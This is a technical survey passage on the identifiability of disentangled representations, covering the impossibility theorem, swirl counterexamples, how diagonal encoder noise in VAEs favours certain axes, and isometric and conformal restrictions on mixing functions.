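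The swirl and the state-dependent rotation both divide the space into slices and turn each slice by its own angle. A slice is a ring in the swirl and the set of all points with the same s in the state-dependent rotation. A Gaussian also has constant density along each ring, so the rotation angle of a Gaussian code can depend on the code's own radius, without any state.

Buchholz and colleagues give a general form of the swirl that works in any number of dimensions and around any centre inside the cube. The rotation can vary with radius in any smooth way, provided it fades to zero before the boundary. Several swirls can also be applied in sequence. Because a can be arbitrarily small, there are false models arbitrarily close to the true one, and a continuous path of models that fit the data equally well connects the true model to one that thoroughly mixes the factors.

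Partial knowledge of the mixing function does not remove these rivals. Suppose an experimenter labels every picture in which position or hue is close to either end of its range. The experimenter then knows f near the border of the square. Uncountably many smooth rivals still agree with f there, match the data exactly and blend the factors in the interior.

The ambiguity also arises when the factors aren't uniform, because one can convert them to percentiles, apply a swirl and convert back. Sometimes the conversion is unnecessary. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives an example with a density that equals 1 on a middle interval and falls off like a Gaussian on both sides. Two independent factors with this density have a flat joint density over a square, so a swirl can be applied directly inside it.

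Swirls and state-dependent rotations are both special cases of stirring. Think of the distribution as a fluid that is denser where p is higher, and let a velocity field X push the points along. Buchholz and colleagues recall the condition for the density to stay the same at every moment, which is that the divergence of pX is zero. In other words, as much probability flows into each small region as flows out. With two factors, take any smooth function H(u₁, u₂) that is constant near the border and set

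X = (1/p) (∂H/∂u₂, −∂H/∂u₁).

The divergence of pX is ∂²H/∂u₁∂u₂ − ∂²H/∂u₂∂u₁ = 0, so the flow along X preserves p. Almost every choice of H therefore produces another family of alternative factors. When p is uniform and H depends only on the distance from a centre, the flow moves points in circles around that centre.

### Through the Gaussian and back

A swirl blends the factors inside its circle and leaves the rest alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, construct maps that blend them nearly everywhere. Their Theorem 1 concerns d factors, with d at least 2, whose joint density is the product p₁(u₁) … p_d(u_d). For any such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps m that preserve the distribution and satisfy

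∂mᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and every j, at almost every point.

Every output then responds to every factor, and the researchers call such a pair of codes completely entangled. The proof reuses the old factor rotation inside a change of scale:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, vᵢ = Fᵢ(uᵢ). The result is uniform.
2. Apply the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, wᵢ = Φ⁻¹(vᵢ). The result is an isotropic Gaussian.
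3. Multiply w by an orthogonal matrix A, a rotation or reflection, that has no zero entries. The result is still an isotropic Gaussian.
4. Undo the changes of scale by applying Φ and then Fᵢ⁻¹ to each coordinate.

The table shows three pairs of factor values at each of these steps. Both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, so their values are already percentiles. A is a rotation by 45 degrees.

| Factors u | As Gaussian values | After the rotation | Output m(u) |
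|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.842) | (−0.595, 0.595) | (0.276, 0.724) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.253, 0.842) | (−0.416, 0.774) | (0.339, 0.781) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.282) | (−0.906, 0.906) | (0.182, 0.818) |

Only u₁ changes between the first and second rows, and only u₂ changes between the first and third, yet both outputs change each time. The outputs still fill the unit square evenly, just as the factors do. The code's mean correlation coefficient with the true factors is 0.69.

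The Jacobian shows why A must have no zero entries. By the chain rule, ∂mᵢ/∂uⱼ is Aᵢⱼ times positive numbers that come from the changes of scale, so it is zero only where Aᵢⱼ is zero. At the point (0.5, 0.8), the rows of the Jacobian are (0.592, −0.844) and (0.592, 0.844). The determinant is 1, as it must be for a map that preserves orientation and the uniform distribution.

With two factors, any rotation angle works except multiples of 90 degrees. For more factors, Locatello and colleagues use a reflection A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. They set v₁ = √α for some α between 0 and 0.5, and make the other entries equal. With three factors and α = 0.25, the rows of A are (0.5, −0.612, −0.612), (−0.612, 0.25, −0.75) and (−0.612, −0.75, 0.25). Each value of α gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many.

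Many variational autoencoders assume standard Gaussian factors, so the changes of scale are unnecessary and applying A alone gives an alternative set of factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that this prior makes the problem worse, because it adds the rotation ambiguity of linear factor analysis to the nonlinear ambiguity.

### What the theorem assumes

Suppose that some method turns the disc pictures into a perfectly disentangled code for position and hue. A second rendering program could draw two numbers û₁ and û₂ from the same distribution, apply m⁻¹ to them and pass the result to the first program. Its hidden factors are û = m(u), and its pictures have the same distribution as before. A method that receives only the pictures will return the same code for both programs. For the second program, that code is completely entangled, because position and hue each depend on both û₁ and û₂.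 So the method must fail for at least one of the two programs.

It is reasonable to believe that nobody would write the second program, but this is an assumption about how the data were generated, and it cannot be inferred from the pictures alone.

The argument assumes that the learner receives only independent samples of x from the same distribution, with no labels and no order in time. If the samples were successive frames of a film, a rival model would also have to match how one frame follows another, and a map that preserves the distribution of single frames may not do that. Hyvärinen and colleagues make the same point about Darmois's construction.

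The theorem also assumes a factorised prior, in which the factors are independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) keep this restriction in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the longer journal version, but expect a similar result without it. The other constructions suggest how to get one. Darmois's construction turns dependent factors into independent uniform ones, so one can apply it to u, mix the results with the rotated-Gaussian construction and then invert Darmois's construction. The resulting map preserves the dependent distribution, so even knowing exactly how the factors depend on one another would not rule it out. Gresele and colleagues accordingly conclude that no single fixed prior, factorised or not, is sufficient for identifiability.

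The class of models must be unrestricted so that it contains the rival, whose mixing function f ∘ m⁻¹ is usually more complicated than f. Requiring mixing functions to be linear, for example, would exclude the rival unless m were also linear.

Finally, the factors must have a density, which discrete factors do not. Take two independent coins that land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.4, and let each of the four outcomes produce a different picture. The pictures have probabilities 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42. Up to relabelling, only one arrangement of these numbers in a two-by-two table makes the rows and columns independent, so the two coins can be recovered from the data. With fair coins, all four pictures are equally common, every arrangement works, and the ambiguity returns. A gap in a continuous distribution helps less. If position is never between 0.4 and 0.6, the rotated-Gaussian map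 jumps across the gap and could be rejected for not being smooth, but a swirl on one side of the gap is still smooth, so the ambiguity remains.

Under these assumptions, both sets of factors remain equally plausible even after infinitely many pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as nearest-neighbour classification converges to the right answer as labelled examples accumulate.

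Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement requires inductive biases on both the model and the data. An assumption built into the model selects one solution from the infinitely many that fit. For instance, a method that always chooses the simplest decoder might settle on the same code every time. Whether that code contains position and hue depends on whether the real rendering program is also the simplest one that could have produced the pictures, which is an assumption about the data. With only the assumption about the model, a method can be consistently wrong, like the observer who set σ = 1 for a program that used σ = 10.

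"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" stresses that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. The paper also reports training more than 12,000 models to test existing methods.

### Was the result already known?

Readers of the 1999 article may find little new in the theorem. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it as "a slight variation" on Darmois's construction. Locatello and colleagues write that the result may not surprise readers who know the literature on causality or independent component analysis, and they cite the 1999 article for similar results. They claim that their new contribution is the explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other, including for distributions that a rotation would change, such as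 the uniform.

The 2019 proof makes a real but modest addition to earlier results. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown that infinitely many solutions exist, and the swirl already blends uniform factors. The new guarantee is that, for any factorised density, every output responds to every factor almost everywhere. The paper's timing mattered more than its mathematics, because most of the leading disentanglement methods of the day tried to make the aggregated posterior factorise. Since u and m(u) have the same factorised distribution, achieving this cannot show whether a code has found u or m(u).

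Two years later, the first version of *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan, 2021) included a theorem that conflicted with the old result and appeared to allow recovery of the factors without supervision. The theorem replaced independence with a weaker condition called independent support. The support of a code is the region where its values can fall, and it is independent if the range of each coordinate is the same whatever the values of the others. For two coordinates that each vary over an interval, this makes the region a rectangle. According to the theorem, if two continuous codes have bounded, independent supports and carry the same information about the data, then they differ only by reordering and by a reparametrisation of each coordinate.

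Ghosh and colleagues refuted the theorem with the swirl. They took u uniform on the square from −1 to 1, let x = Au for an invertible matrix A, and compared the true factors with their swirled version. Each version is a continuous function of x and of the other version, so the two carry the same information. Both are bounded and fill the same square, so they have independent support. Every premise holds, yet the swirl mixes the two coordinates. The theorem seemed plausible because rotating a square gives a diamond, which is not a rectangle with sides along the axes, but the swirl maps the square onto itself.

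The condition fails because it constrains only the outline of the distribution, which a swirl leaves unchanged. The counterexample does not need uniform factors, because any distribution that fills the square, even one with dependent coordinates, still fills it after a swirl. Ghosh and colleagues note that a nonlinear mixture would work as well as the linear one. They credit the construction to the 1999 article.

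Wang and Jordan accepted the point and uploaded a revised version in February 2022 with an additional assumption, which restricts how the factors in two alternative codes may relate to each other. Ghosh and colleagues object that identifiability assumptions usually concern the process that generates the data, such as the form of the mixing function, and that it is unclear what the new assumption implies about that process or how to test it. The objection is strong because checking how a learned code relates to the true factors requires knowing those factors, and a condition that rules out the alternative codes that cause the ambiguity comes close to assuming the conclusion.

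Ghosh and colleagues caution that any added assumption must exclude the swirl, the rotated Gaussian and Darmois's solution, but excluding them is not sufficient. There may be other rivals that nobody has constructed yet, so to establish identifiability, one has to prove that no blending rival remains in the class.

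## Why do variational autoencoders sometimes find the right factors anyway?

Variational autoencoders trained without labels sometimes produce codes that look disentangled. In an example from *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018), changing one coordinate of the code for a photograph of a face turns the head and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. The impossibility theorem allows this because it rules out only a method that works for every mixing function, but it gives no reason to expect such success. Making the coordinates independent cannot be the whole explanation, because a completely entangled code can also have independent coordinates.

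A better explanation is the form of the encoder's noise. Engineers usually make this noise uncorrelated between coordinates to save computation, which makes some rotations of the code score better than others. Whether the best-scoring rotation aligns with the true factors depends on the images.

### The objective and the pressure for independence

Without the state s, the objective for a single picture x is

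(average of log p(x | z) over draws of z from q(z | x)) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)).

With a Gaussian decoder the first term is minus a squared error, apart from constants. The whole expression also equals

log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)),

where p(z | x), the posterior, is the exact distribution of codes that could have produced x under the current decoder. A divergence is never negative, so the objective is a lower bound on log p(x), and the gap closes only when the encoder's distribution equals the posterior. Two models can therefore fit the pictures equally well and still have different objectives, if the encoder can match the posterior of one and not of the other.

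In the usual design the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each coordinate and nothing else. The covariance matrix of its noise is then diagonal, and the KL penalty becomes

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

Most attempts to improve disentanglement keep this design and add pressure for independence. β-VAE gives the KL penalty a weight β greater than 1. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) … q(z_d)), which is zero exactly when the coordinates of the aggregated posterior are independent. FactorVAE estimates it with a second network trained as an adversary, and β-TCVAE from samples. DIP-VAE penalises the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and a factorised prior. The first of its two versions pushes the covariances between the encoder's means towards zero. AnnealedVAE starts with a code that can carry little information and gradually raises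 the limit, so that training can pick up one factor at a time.

### Twelve thousand models

In 2019 Locatello and colleagues compared these methods, using the same architecture and ten code coordinates for every network. They trained 12,600 models, covering every combination of six methods (counting the two versions of DIP-VAE separately), six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. Four of the data sets were standard benchmarks, including dSprites, which contains images of simple two-dimensional shapes that vary in five known ways. The other three were variants of dSprites with random colours, a noisy background, or a background cut from Munch's *The Scream*.

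They judged the models by six scores, all of which require knowing the true factors. The mutual information gap, for example, finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor and subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, so a factor spread evenly over two coordinates scores zero. Five of the six scores tended to agree.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores, on average over the data sets. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, so a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

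Without labels, it is hard to tell which runs got lucky. Locatello and colleagues tried using the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the training objective and the total correlation, but none tracked the disentanglement scores consistently. They also tested whether good settings transfer, by taking the setting that scored best in one case and measuring how often it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in another case with a different seed.

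| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A coin toss would give about 50%. The top left figure is respectable, but it applies to a user who already has labels for the data set. The bottom right figure applies better to someone with new data and no labels.

Another finding concerns independence itself. A variational autoencoder has two codes, the noisy sample z that the decoder receives during training and the mean μ that researchers afterwards use as the representation. As the regularisation grew stronger, the coordinates of the sample became less correlated, as the methods intended, while the coordinates of the mean generally became more correlated. (DIP-VAE's first version was the exception, because it penalises correlation between the means directly.)

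Noise can make latent samples nearly uncorrelated even when their means are strongly correlated. Suppose two nearly unused coordinates both have the mean 0.1w, where w is a standard Gaussian variable, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.99 to each. The means have a correlation of 1, but the samples have variance 1 and covariance 0.01, so their correlation is 0.01. A penalty on dependence between the samples would therefore do little to discourage the duplication.

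Locatello and colleagues also checked whether disentangled codes are useful. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from the codes, using 100 or 10,000 labelled examples, and found no reliable sign that classifiers needed fewer labels when the codes were more disentangled. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models were reliably disentangled.

The seed may matter partly because of the impossibility theorem, with each run finding a different one of many equally good codes. But Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, point out other possible causes. Some runs may stop short of the best value of the objective, the scores may react to harmless changes, and the data sets are finite. They also argue that the codes are not all equally good.

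### What a rotation does to uneven noise

Their argument starts from the rotation that costs nothing when the prior is isotropic and the encoder may use any Gaussian noise. Mathieu and colleagues, who proved that result, also worked out what β does in the Gaussian case. Up to a change of scale, training with weight β is the same as training with the ordinary objective plus the extra term

((β − 1)/2) log det S(x),

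where S(x) is the covariance matrix of the encoder's noise. The determinant measures the volume of the noise cloud, and a rotation leaves volume alone. A larger β therefore makes the codes of similar pictures overlap more, without directly favouring any orientation of the code.

Everything changes if the encoder cannot rotate its noise. Suppose that for some disc picture the posterior has variance a = 0.01 in position and b = 0.25 in hue, because a small shift of the disc alters the picture more than a small change of hue. An encoder with diagonal noise can match this posterior exactly. Now rotate the code by θ and build the opposite rotation into the decoder. The new posterior has the covariance matrix R(θ) diag(a, b) R(θ)ᵀ, whose rows are

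(a cos²θ + b sin²θ, (a − b) sin θ cos θ) and ((a − b) sin θ cos θ, a sin²θ + b cos²θ).

The off-diagonal entry is zero only if a = b or θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. At any other angle the encoder cannot match the posterior, and the objective falls even though log p(x) stays the same.

We can calculate how far it falls when the posterior is Gaussian. Let P be the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. The best diagonal noise has variances 1/P₁₁ and 1/P₂₂, and the remaining divergence is ½ log(P₁₁P₂₂/det P). Here the unrotated precisions are 100 and 4. At 45 degrees both diagonal entries equal their average, 52, so it falls by ½ log(52²/400), or 0.96 nats, for this picture.

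| Rotation | Rows of the posterior's covariance | Loss with diagonal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0.01, 0), (0, 0.25) | 0 |
| 10° | (0.017, −0.041), (−0.041, 0.243) | 0.26 nats |
| 45° | (0.13, −0.12), (−0.12, 0.13) | 0.96 nats |
| 90° | (0.25, 0), (0, 0.01) | 0 |

The rotation by 90 degrees is free because it only swaps the coordinates and flips a sign, which is harmless.

Kumar and Poole show more generally that if the posterior's coordinates are independent, a rotation that mixes them keeps them independent only when they are Gaussian with equal variances. This rests on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, as does Comon's result, but here the theorem applies to the noise around each picture's code, so the decoder need not be linear. Kumar and Poole conclude that the rotated-Gaussian construction in the impossibility theorem will usually change the objective of the standard models, even though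 it does not change the distribution of pictures.

Researchers tested this on 4,000 two-dimensional points. Each point was a 2 × 2 matrix W times a pair of standard Gaussian factors, passed through a function such as tanh, plus a little noise. The columns of W had lengths 2 and 1. They trained a small variational autoencoder many times, for varying numbers of steps, and measured the angle between the true factors and the encoder's means. With diagonal noise, the runs with the highest objective converged on a single angle.

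Mathieu and colleagues argue more broadly against a pessimistic reading of the theorem. Because the encoder is noisy, codes that lie close together must decode to similar pictures, so the objective favours smooth, simple codes over convoluted ones that fit the data equally well. They consider rotation the important exception and propose to remove it by changing the prior. On the dSprites shapes, priors with unequal variances gave better disentanglement than the isotropic Gaussian at the same reconstruction quality. A heavy-tailed prior, which also isn't rotationally symmetric, helped too, though less once the tails became very heavy. With the isotropic prior, raising β did not improve disentanglement.

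Diagonal noise only partly rules out the state-dependent rotation. If the variances are unequal and an encoder turns the code gradually with the background brightness s, the objective penalizes every angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees. But if there are only two backgrounds, black and white, and the decoder receives s, then two orders and four combinations of signs give eight codes with the same objective on each background. The choice on black does not constrain the choice on white, so position could be the first coordinate on one background and the second on the other.

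### The directions that the noise selects

So diagonal noise makes some orientations better than others. Rolínek and colleagues worked out which ones, starting from the loss that people actually implement.

In a trained network, the coordinates divide into two groups. The encoder fills the passive ones with noise of variance close to 1, the decoder ignores them, and they incur almost no penalty. The active ones have little noise and are subject to a trade-off that can be worked out in a few steps.

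1. Small noise ε in the code shifts the rebuilt picture by about Jε, where J is the Jacobian of the decoder. With diagonal noise, the average squared shift is Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖²σⱼ², where cⱼ is the j-th column of J.
2. For active coordinates, the part of the penalty that depends on the noise is −½ Σⱼ log σⱼ². Holding the penalty fixed therefore fixes the product of the variances.
3. The smallest shift for a given product comes from making all the terms ‖cⱼ‖²σⱼ² equal, so that coordinates with a large effect on the picture get little noise. What remains is proportional to a power of the product of the column lengths.
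4. Rotating the code changes the column lengths but not the volume that the columns span. For a given volume, the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular.

In their worked example, a linear decoder turns a code (z₁, z₂) into three numbers, 4z₁ + z₂, −3z₁ + z₂ and 5z₁ − z₂. The squared column lengths are 50 and 3, and the lowest possible error is 2√150, or 24.5, in units fixed by the noise budget. If the encoder rotates the code by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5 and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4. The error rises because the rotation makes the column lengths more equal, so the encoder gains less from encoding the less important coordinate less precisely.

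In the example, the two original columns are not quite perpendicular, since their inner product is −4. Rotating the code by about 5 degrees makes them perpendicular and lowers the error further, to 23.2. If the original decoder had generated the data, a slightly wrong code would therefore score better on the objective than the right one.

In the linear case the preferred directions are those of principal component analysis. Its first axis is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later axis is the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that. This limits what we can conclude from Kumar and Poole's experiment, because a single best angle need not be the true one. The best angle is the true one only if the columns of the mixing matrix are perpendicular, and the columns of a random matrix seldom are. In the linear version of their set-up, with columns of lengths 2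 and 1 that meet at 60 degrees, the best code is the true pair of factors rotated by 17 degrees.

To check that diagonal noise is responsible for finding the factors, Rolínek and colleagues trained the same β-VAE with a full covariance matrix, which can adapt to any rotation of the latent space, and a plain autoencoder with no noise. They used dSprites and two artificial data sets, made by mapping a square linearly into three dimensions and nonlinearly into six. The table gives a variant of the mutual information gap, which lies between 0 and 1, with its spread.

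| Data | β-VAE, diagonal noise | β-VAE, full covariance | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |
| Square, linear map | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.71 ± 0.31 | 0.71 ± 0.19 |
| Square, nonlinear map | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.42 ± 0.24 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |

The model with diagonal noise scores best in every row. Without diagonal noise, the β-VAE does about as well as the plain autoencoder, or worse. However, the spreads are wide, and the diagonal model's score of 0.33 on dSprites is modest. Among repeated runs of that model on dSprites, those with the most nearly perpendicular decoder columns also scored best.

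### Does diagonal noise make the factors identifiable?

A preference for perpendicular columns does not guarantee finding the factors. Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, tries to provide that guarantee, and the result at first seems to contradict the impossibility theorem.

Allen states two conditions on a decoder, or equally on a mixing function f. Under C1, the columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular at every point. Under C2, the length of each column changes only with that column's own factor. Write sᵢ for the length of column i. If C1 holds, the density of the pictures on the surface that they occupy is

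p(x) = [p₁(u₁)/s₁] × … × [p_d(u_d)/s_d].

If C2 also holds, the i-th bracket depends only on uᵢ, so the density of the pictures splits into independent parts, one for each factor. Allen defines disentanglement as this kind of split and proves that it occurs exactly when both conditions hold.

The parts are also unique under a further condition. Suppose we rescale each factor so that the picture changes at unit speed as the factor changes, and call the rescaled factors v. Then log p(x) is a sum of functions of the separate vᵢ, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal in these coordinates. If the diagonal entries all differ, the directions of the vᵢ are the only eigenvectors of the matrix. These directions depend only on the density of the pictures, so any second decoder that meets C1 and C2 and gives the same density must have the same directions, up to order and sign.

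Two linear examples with standard Gaussian factors show what the further condition does. If f(u) = (2u₁, u₂), the second derivatives of log p along the axes are −1/4 and −1, so the axes are the only eigenvector directions. If f(u) = (u₁, u₂), both are −1, every direction is an eigenvector, and the factors can again be rotated without changing p.

The theorem is consistent with the impossibility result because Allen assumes that C1 and C2 hold for the true mixing function as well as for the learned decoder. The impossibility theorem puts no restriction on f, so the rival f ∘ m⁻¹ is always available. For f(u) = (2u₁, u₂), a rival built from a 45-degree rotation has Jacobian columns with an inner product of 1.5 in absolute value. They are not perpendicular, so C1 excludes it.

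This is a strong assumption. After the rescaling, the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular, so f preserves lengths. The pictures therefore lie on a surface that may be curled, like a sheet of paper, but not stretched. Any two sets of such coordinates on this surface can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. This makes the problem linear, so Comon's theorem applies. This suggests that Allen's condition on the second derivatives is stricter than necessary in some cases. For uniform factors, the second derivatives are all zero and the condition fails, yet Comon's theorem still identifies the axes of a square.

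The coloured disc violates C2 because the length of the column for position depends on hue. Moving the disc changes the picture only around its edge, by an amount proportional to the contrast between the disc and the white background. In RGB values, pure red is at distance 1.41 from white and pure yellow is at distance 1, so the column is about 41% longer when the disc is red than when it is yellow. C1 still holds, because the effects at opposite edges cancel in the inner product.

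Allen proves that the network recovers independent components of the pictures, but these may not be the factors that generated them. Suppose the true model is linear with Gaussian factors, x = Wu, and write W = USVᵀ, where U has perpendicular columns of length 1, S is diagonal and V is a rotation. A linear variational autoencoder with diagonal noise finds US when the entries of S are distinct, and its code is Vᵀu. The code therefore recovers the original factors only when V does not mix them. Allen acknowledges that V cannot be learned from the data, but says that "this is not a lack of identification", because V has no bearing on the distribution of the data. That is true of the distribution, but someone who wants to recover the two voices from the microphones needs V.

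Then there is the step from diagonal noise to the two conditions. When the encoder's covariance is free, the objective is highest for

Σₓ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) × (average over the noise of JᵀJ − H),

where Σₓ is the encoder's covariance for picture x, σ² is the variance of the decoder's noise, and H collects the decoder's second derivatives, weighted by the reconstruction error. If Σₓ is diagonal, the right-hand side must be diagonal too. This suggests a diagonal JᵀJ, which is C1. But the equation constrains only an average over the noise, and only the difference between two matrices, whose off-diagonal parts might cancel. Allen assumes that they don't, and then derives C1 near each code and C2 to a first approximation.

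A further weakness is that an encoder restricted to diagonal noise only has to satisfy the diagonal part of this equation. Off-diagonal terms on the right-hand side lower the objective, as in the table of rotations, but they can still occur. A linear decoder can remove them by rotating without worsening the fit, but a nonlinear decoder may fit the pictures less well if it removes them. Allen writes that diagonal noise promotes the conditions "in expectation", and suggests this looseness as a possible reason why disentanglement was so unreliable in the 2019 study.

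The experiments fit this more cautious claim. On dSprites, Allen trained networks with diagonal and with full covariance, five runs each. With diagonal covariance, both the mutual information gap and the diagonality of the matrices in the equation broadly rose with β, but with full covariance there was no clear trend. JᵀJ was visibly more diagonal than H, as expected if C1 is easier to obtain than C2. On photographs of faces, whose true factors are unknown, JᵀJ again had a diagonal pattern only with diagonal covariance.

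Allen attributes the effect of β to wider noise, which spreads the pressure over more of the code space. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement. Mathieu and colleagues saw no gain from raising β on the same shapes, but they used a different score, which may explain the disagreement.

### Changing the pictures and keeping the factors

If the network follows the directions in which pictures vary most, its success on the benchmarks depends on how the benchmark pictures were drawn. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, 1.1u₁ and u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are standard Gaussian factors. The pixels are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, so the preferred axes are the factors themselves. Adding a third pixel, 0.3(u₁ + u₂), leaves the factors unchanged and just as easy to read off, and raises the total variance by only 8%, but it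 turns the preferred axes by 20 degrees. If the first pixel were 2u₁, they would turn by less than 2 degrees, so recovery is most fragile when the factors have similar effects on the picture.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius ran this kind of test on standard benchmark data sets in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. They mildly transformed each image, which changed the variance slightly and preserved the generating factors perfectly. The leading variational methods then failed to produce disentangled codes. A non-variational method performed as well as before, which shows that the modified images still contained the information needed to find the factors.

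Diagonal noise makes the model prefer certain axes, and the factors in the classical data sets happen to lie along those axes. When Zietlow and colleagues removed this alignment, the models no longer disentangled the factors. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that these models discover factors in general. It also matches Locatello and colleagues' conclusion that a method needs one assumption about the model and another about the data.

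*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) attributes disentanglement almost entirely to the data. It argues that a variational autoencoder organises its code by the distances between pictures under the reconstruction loss, and that in the usual benchmarks these distances "accidentally correlate" with the factors. Changing the loss or the pictures can break the correlation, and the paper uses this to describe an adversarial data set. It goes too far in claiming that disentanglement owes nothing to special algorithmic choices or to the regularisation term. On dSprites, with the pictures and the squared-error loss unchanged, Rolínek and colleagues' disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12 when they gave the encoder a full covariance matrix.

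## Which restrictions on the mixing function remove the ambiguity?

In the impossibility theorem, every alternative model has a mixing function of the form f ∘ m, where m blends the factors without changing their distribution. If we know the true mixing function belongs to some class, we can rule out every alternative whose mixing function is outside it. The diagonal noise of a variational autoencoder acts somewhat like such a restriction, because it favours decoders whose Jacobian columns are perpendicular. Several theorems include a restriction on the mixing function as an explicit assumption and characterise the alternatives that remain.

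Buchholz and colleagues define identifiability relative to a class of mixing functions, a class of factor distributions and a group of permitted changes to the factors. A model from these classes applies a mixing function f to factors u to produce data f(u). The classes are identifiable up to the group if, whenever two models f(u) and f′(u′) have the same distribution, the map f′⁻¹ ∘ f is a permitted change. In Comon's theorem, the functions are the invertible matrices, at most one factor is Gaussian, and the permitted changes are reordering and rescaling. The map has to be a permitted change only on factor values that occur in the data, since two functions can agree on those and differ elsewhere.

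A smaller class makes identifiability easier to prove, but fewer real mixing functions belong to it.

The state-dependent rotation is a useful test for comparing classes. Count the background brightness s as a third factor, so that x = f(s, u₁, u₂). With Gaussian u₁ and u₂, the rotation is the measure-preserving map m(s, u) = (s, R(θ(s))u). If w stands for R(θ(s))u, the Jacobian M of m has the rows

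(1, 0, 0), (−θ′w₂, cos θ, −sin θ) and (θ′w₁, sin θ, cos θ).

For a disc at u = (1, 0.5) with brightness 2/3, and θ(s) = 90° × s, the rows of M, the Jacobian of m, are (1, 0, 0), (−1.75, 0.5, −0.87) and (0.11, 0.87, 0.5). By the chain rule, the rival f ∘ m has the Jacobian JM, where J is the Jacobian of f at the rotated point. A restriction rules out the rival if JM lacks a property it requires.

### Maps that preserve lengths or angles

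A function is a local isometry if a small step in the factors changes the picture by a step of the same length. Equivalently, JᵀJ = I, so the columns of J are perpendicular and have length 1. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, prove that the factors can be recovered if the function is a local isometry and the factors are non-Gaussian. As with Allen's theorem, preserving lengths makes the problem linear, so Comon's theorem applies. The factors can still be recovered if each is first rescaled separately, for example by recording position on a logarithmic scale.

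The rival fails this test because the first column of M has length √(1 + θ′²‖u‖²), which is 2.02 for the example disc, and an isometric f leaves that length unchanged. If the angle were the same for every s, θ′ would be zero and the rival would pass. The isometry condition therefore excludes rotations whose angle varies with s, but excluding a fixed rotation also requires non-Gaussian factors.

The proof comes with a method for recovering the factors. An algorithm called Hessian eigenmaps finds each picture's nearest neighbours, fits a flat patch through them, and joins the patches into one set of coordinates. With unlimited data, these coordinates equal the factors up to a linear map, which linear independent component analysis then finds.

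To test the isometry assumption, Horan and colleagues made pictures with StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic images. They varied two directions in its internal code, such as a cat's pose and the colour of its fur, and kept everything else fixed. On the cat pictures, their method had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.970, against 0.390 for an autoencoder. It recovered the factors in all eight sets of pictures, while the autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis. This is good evidence because StyleGAN2 was not designed to be isometric. But the researchers chose the directions by principal component analysis of the internal code, which made the factors perpendicular in that code and may have helped the method.

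One defence of assuming that the mixing function is isometric is that an isometric parametrisation can approximate any smooth surface as closely as one likes. But the coordinates of that parametrisation must also be the factors we want. Images of a coloured disc that varies in position and hue break the isometry condition, because how much the image changes when the disc moves depends on its hue, and rescaling position and hue separately cannot fix that.

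A looser restriction is that the mixing function preserves angles, which makes it a conformal map. Its Jacobian is then J = λ(u)O(u), where O(u) has perpendicular columns of length 1 and λ(u) is a number. At each point the map stretches equally in every direction, but the amount can vary from point to point, as in Mercator's map of the world.

In three or more dimensions this leaves surprisingly little freedom. Liouville's theorem states that every conformal map from a connected region of n-dimensional space into the same space, with n at least 3, has the form

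f(x) = b + αA(x − a)/‖x − a‖^ε,

where A is a rotation or reflection, α is a number, a and b are vectors, and ε is 0 or 2. With ε = 0 the map only shifts, turns and rescales. With ε = 2 it also turns space inside out around the point a. In three dimensions, ten numbers specify the whole map.

Pictures have many more dimensions than factors, and there are many conformal maps into a larger space. But Liouville's theorem still applies, because f′⁻¹ ∘ f maps factors to factors and is itself conformal. Buchholz and colleagues use it to prove that conformal mixtures of three or more factors are identifiable up to order, sign, shifts and one common rescaling, if at most one factor is Gaussian and the densities are reasonably regular. Inversion, which turns space inside out, can't give another solution when the factors fill a box, because it bends some of the box's flat faces into pieces of spheres.

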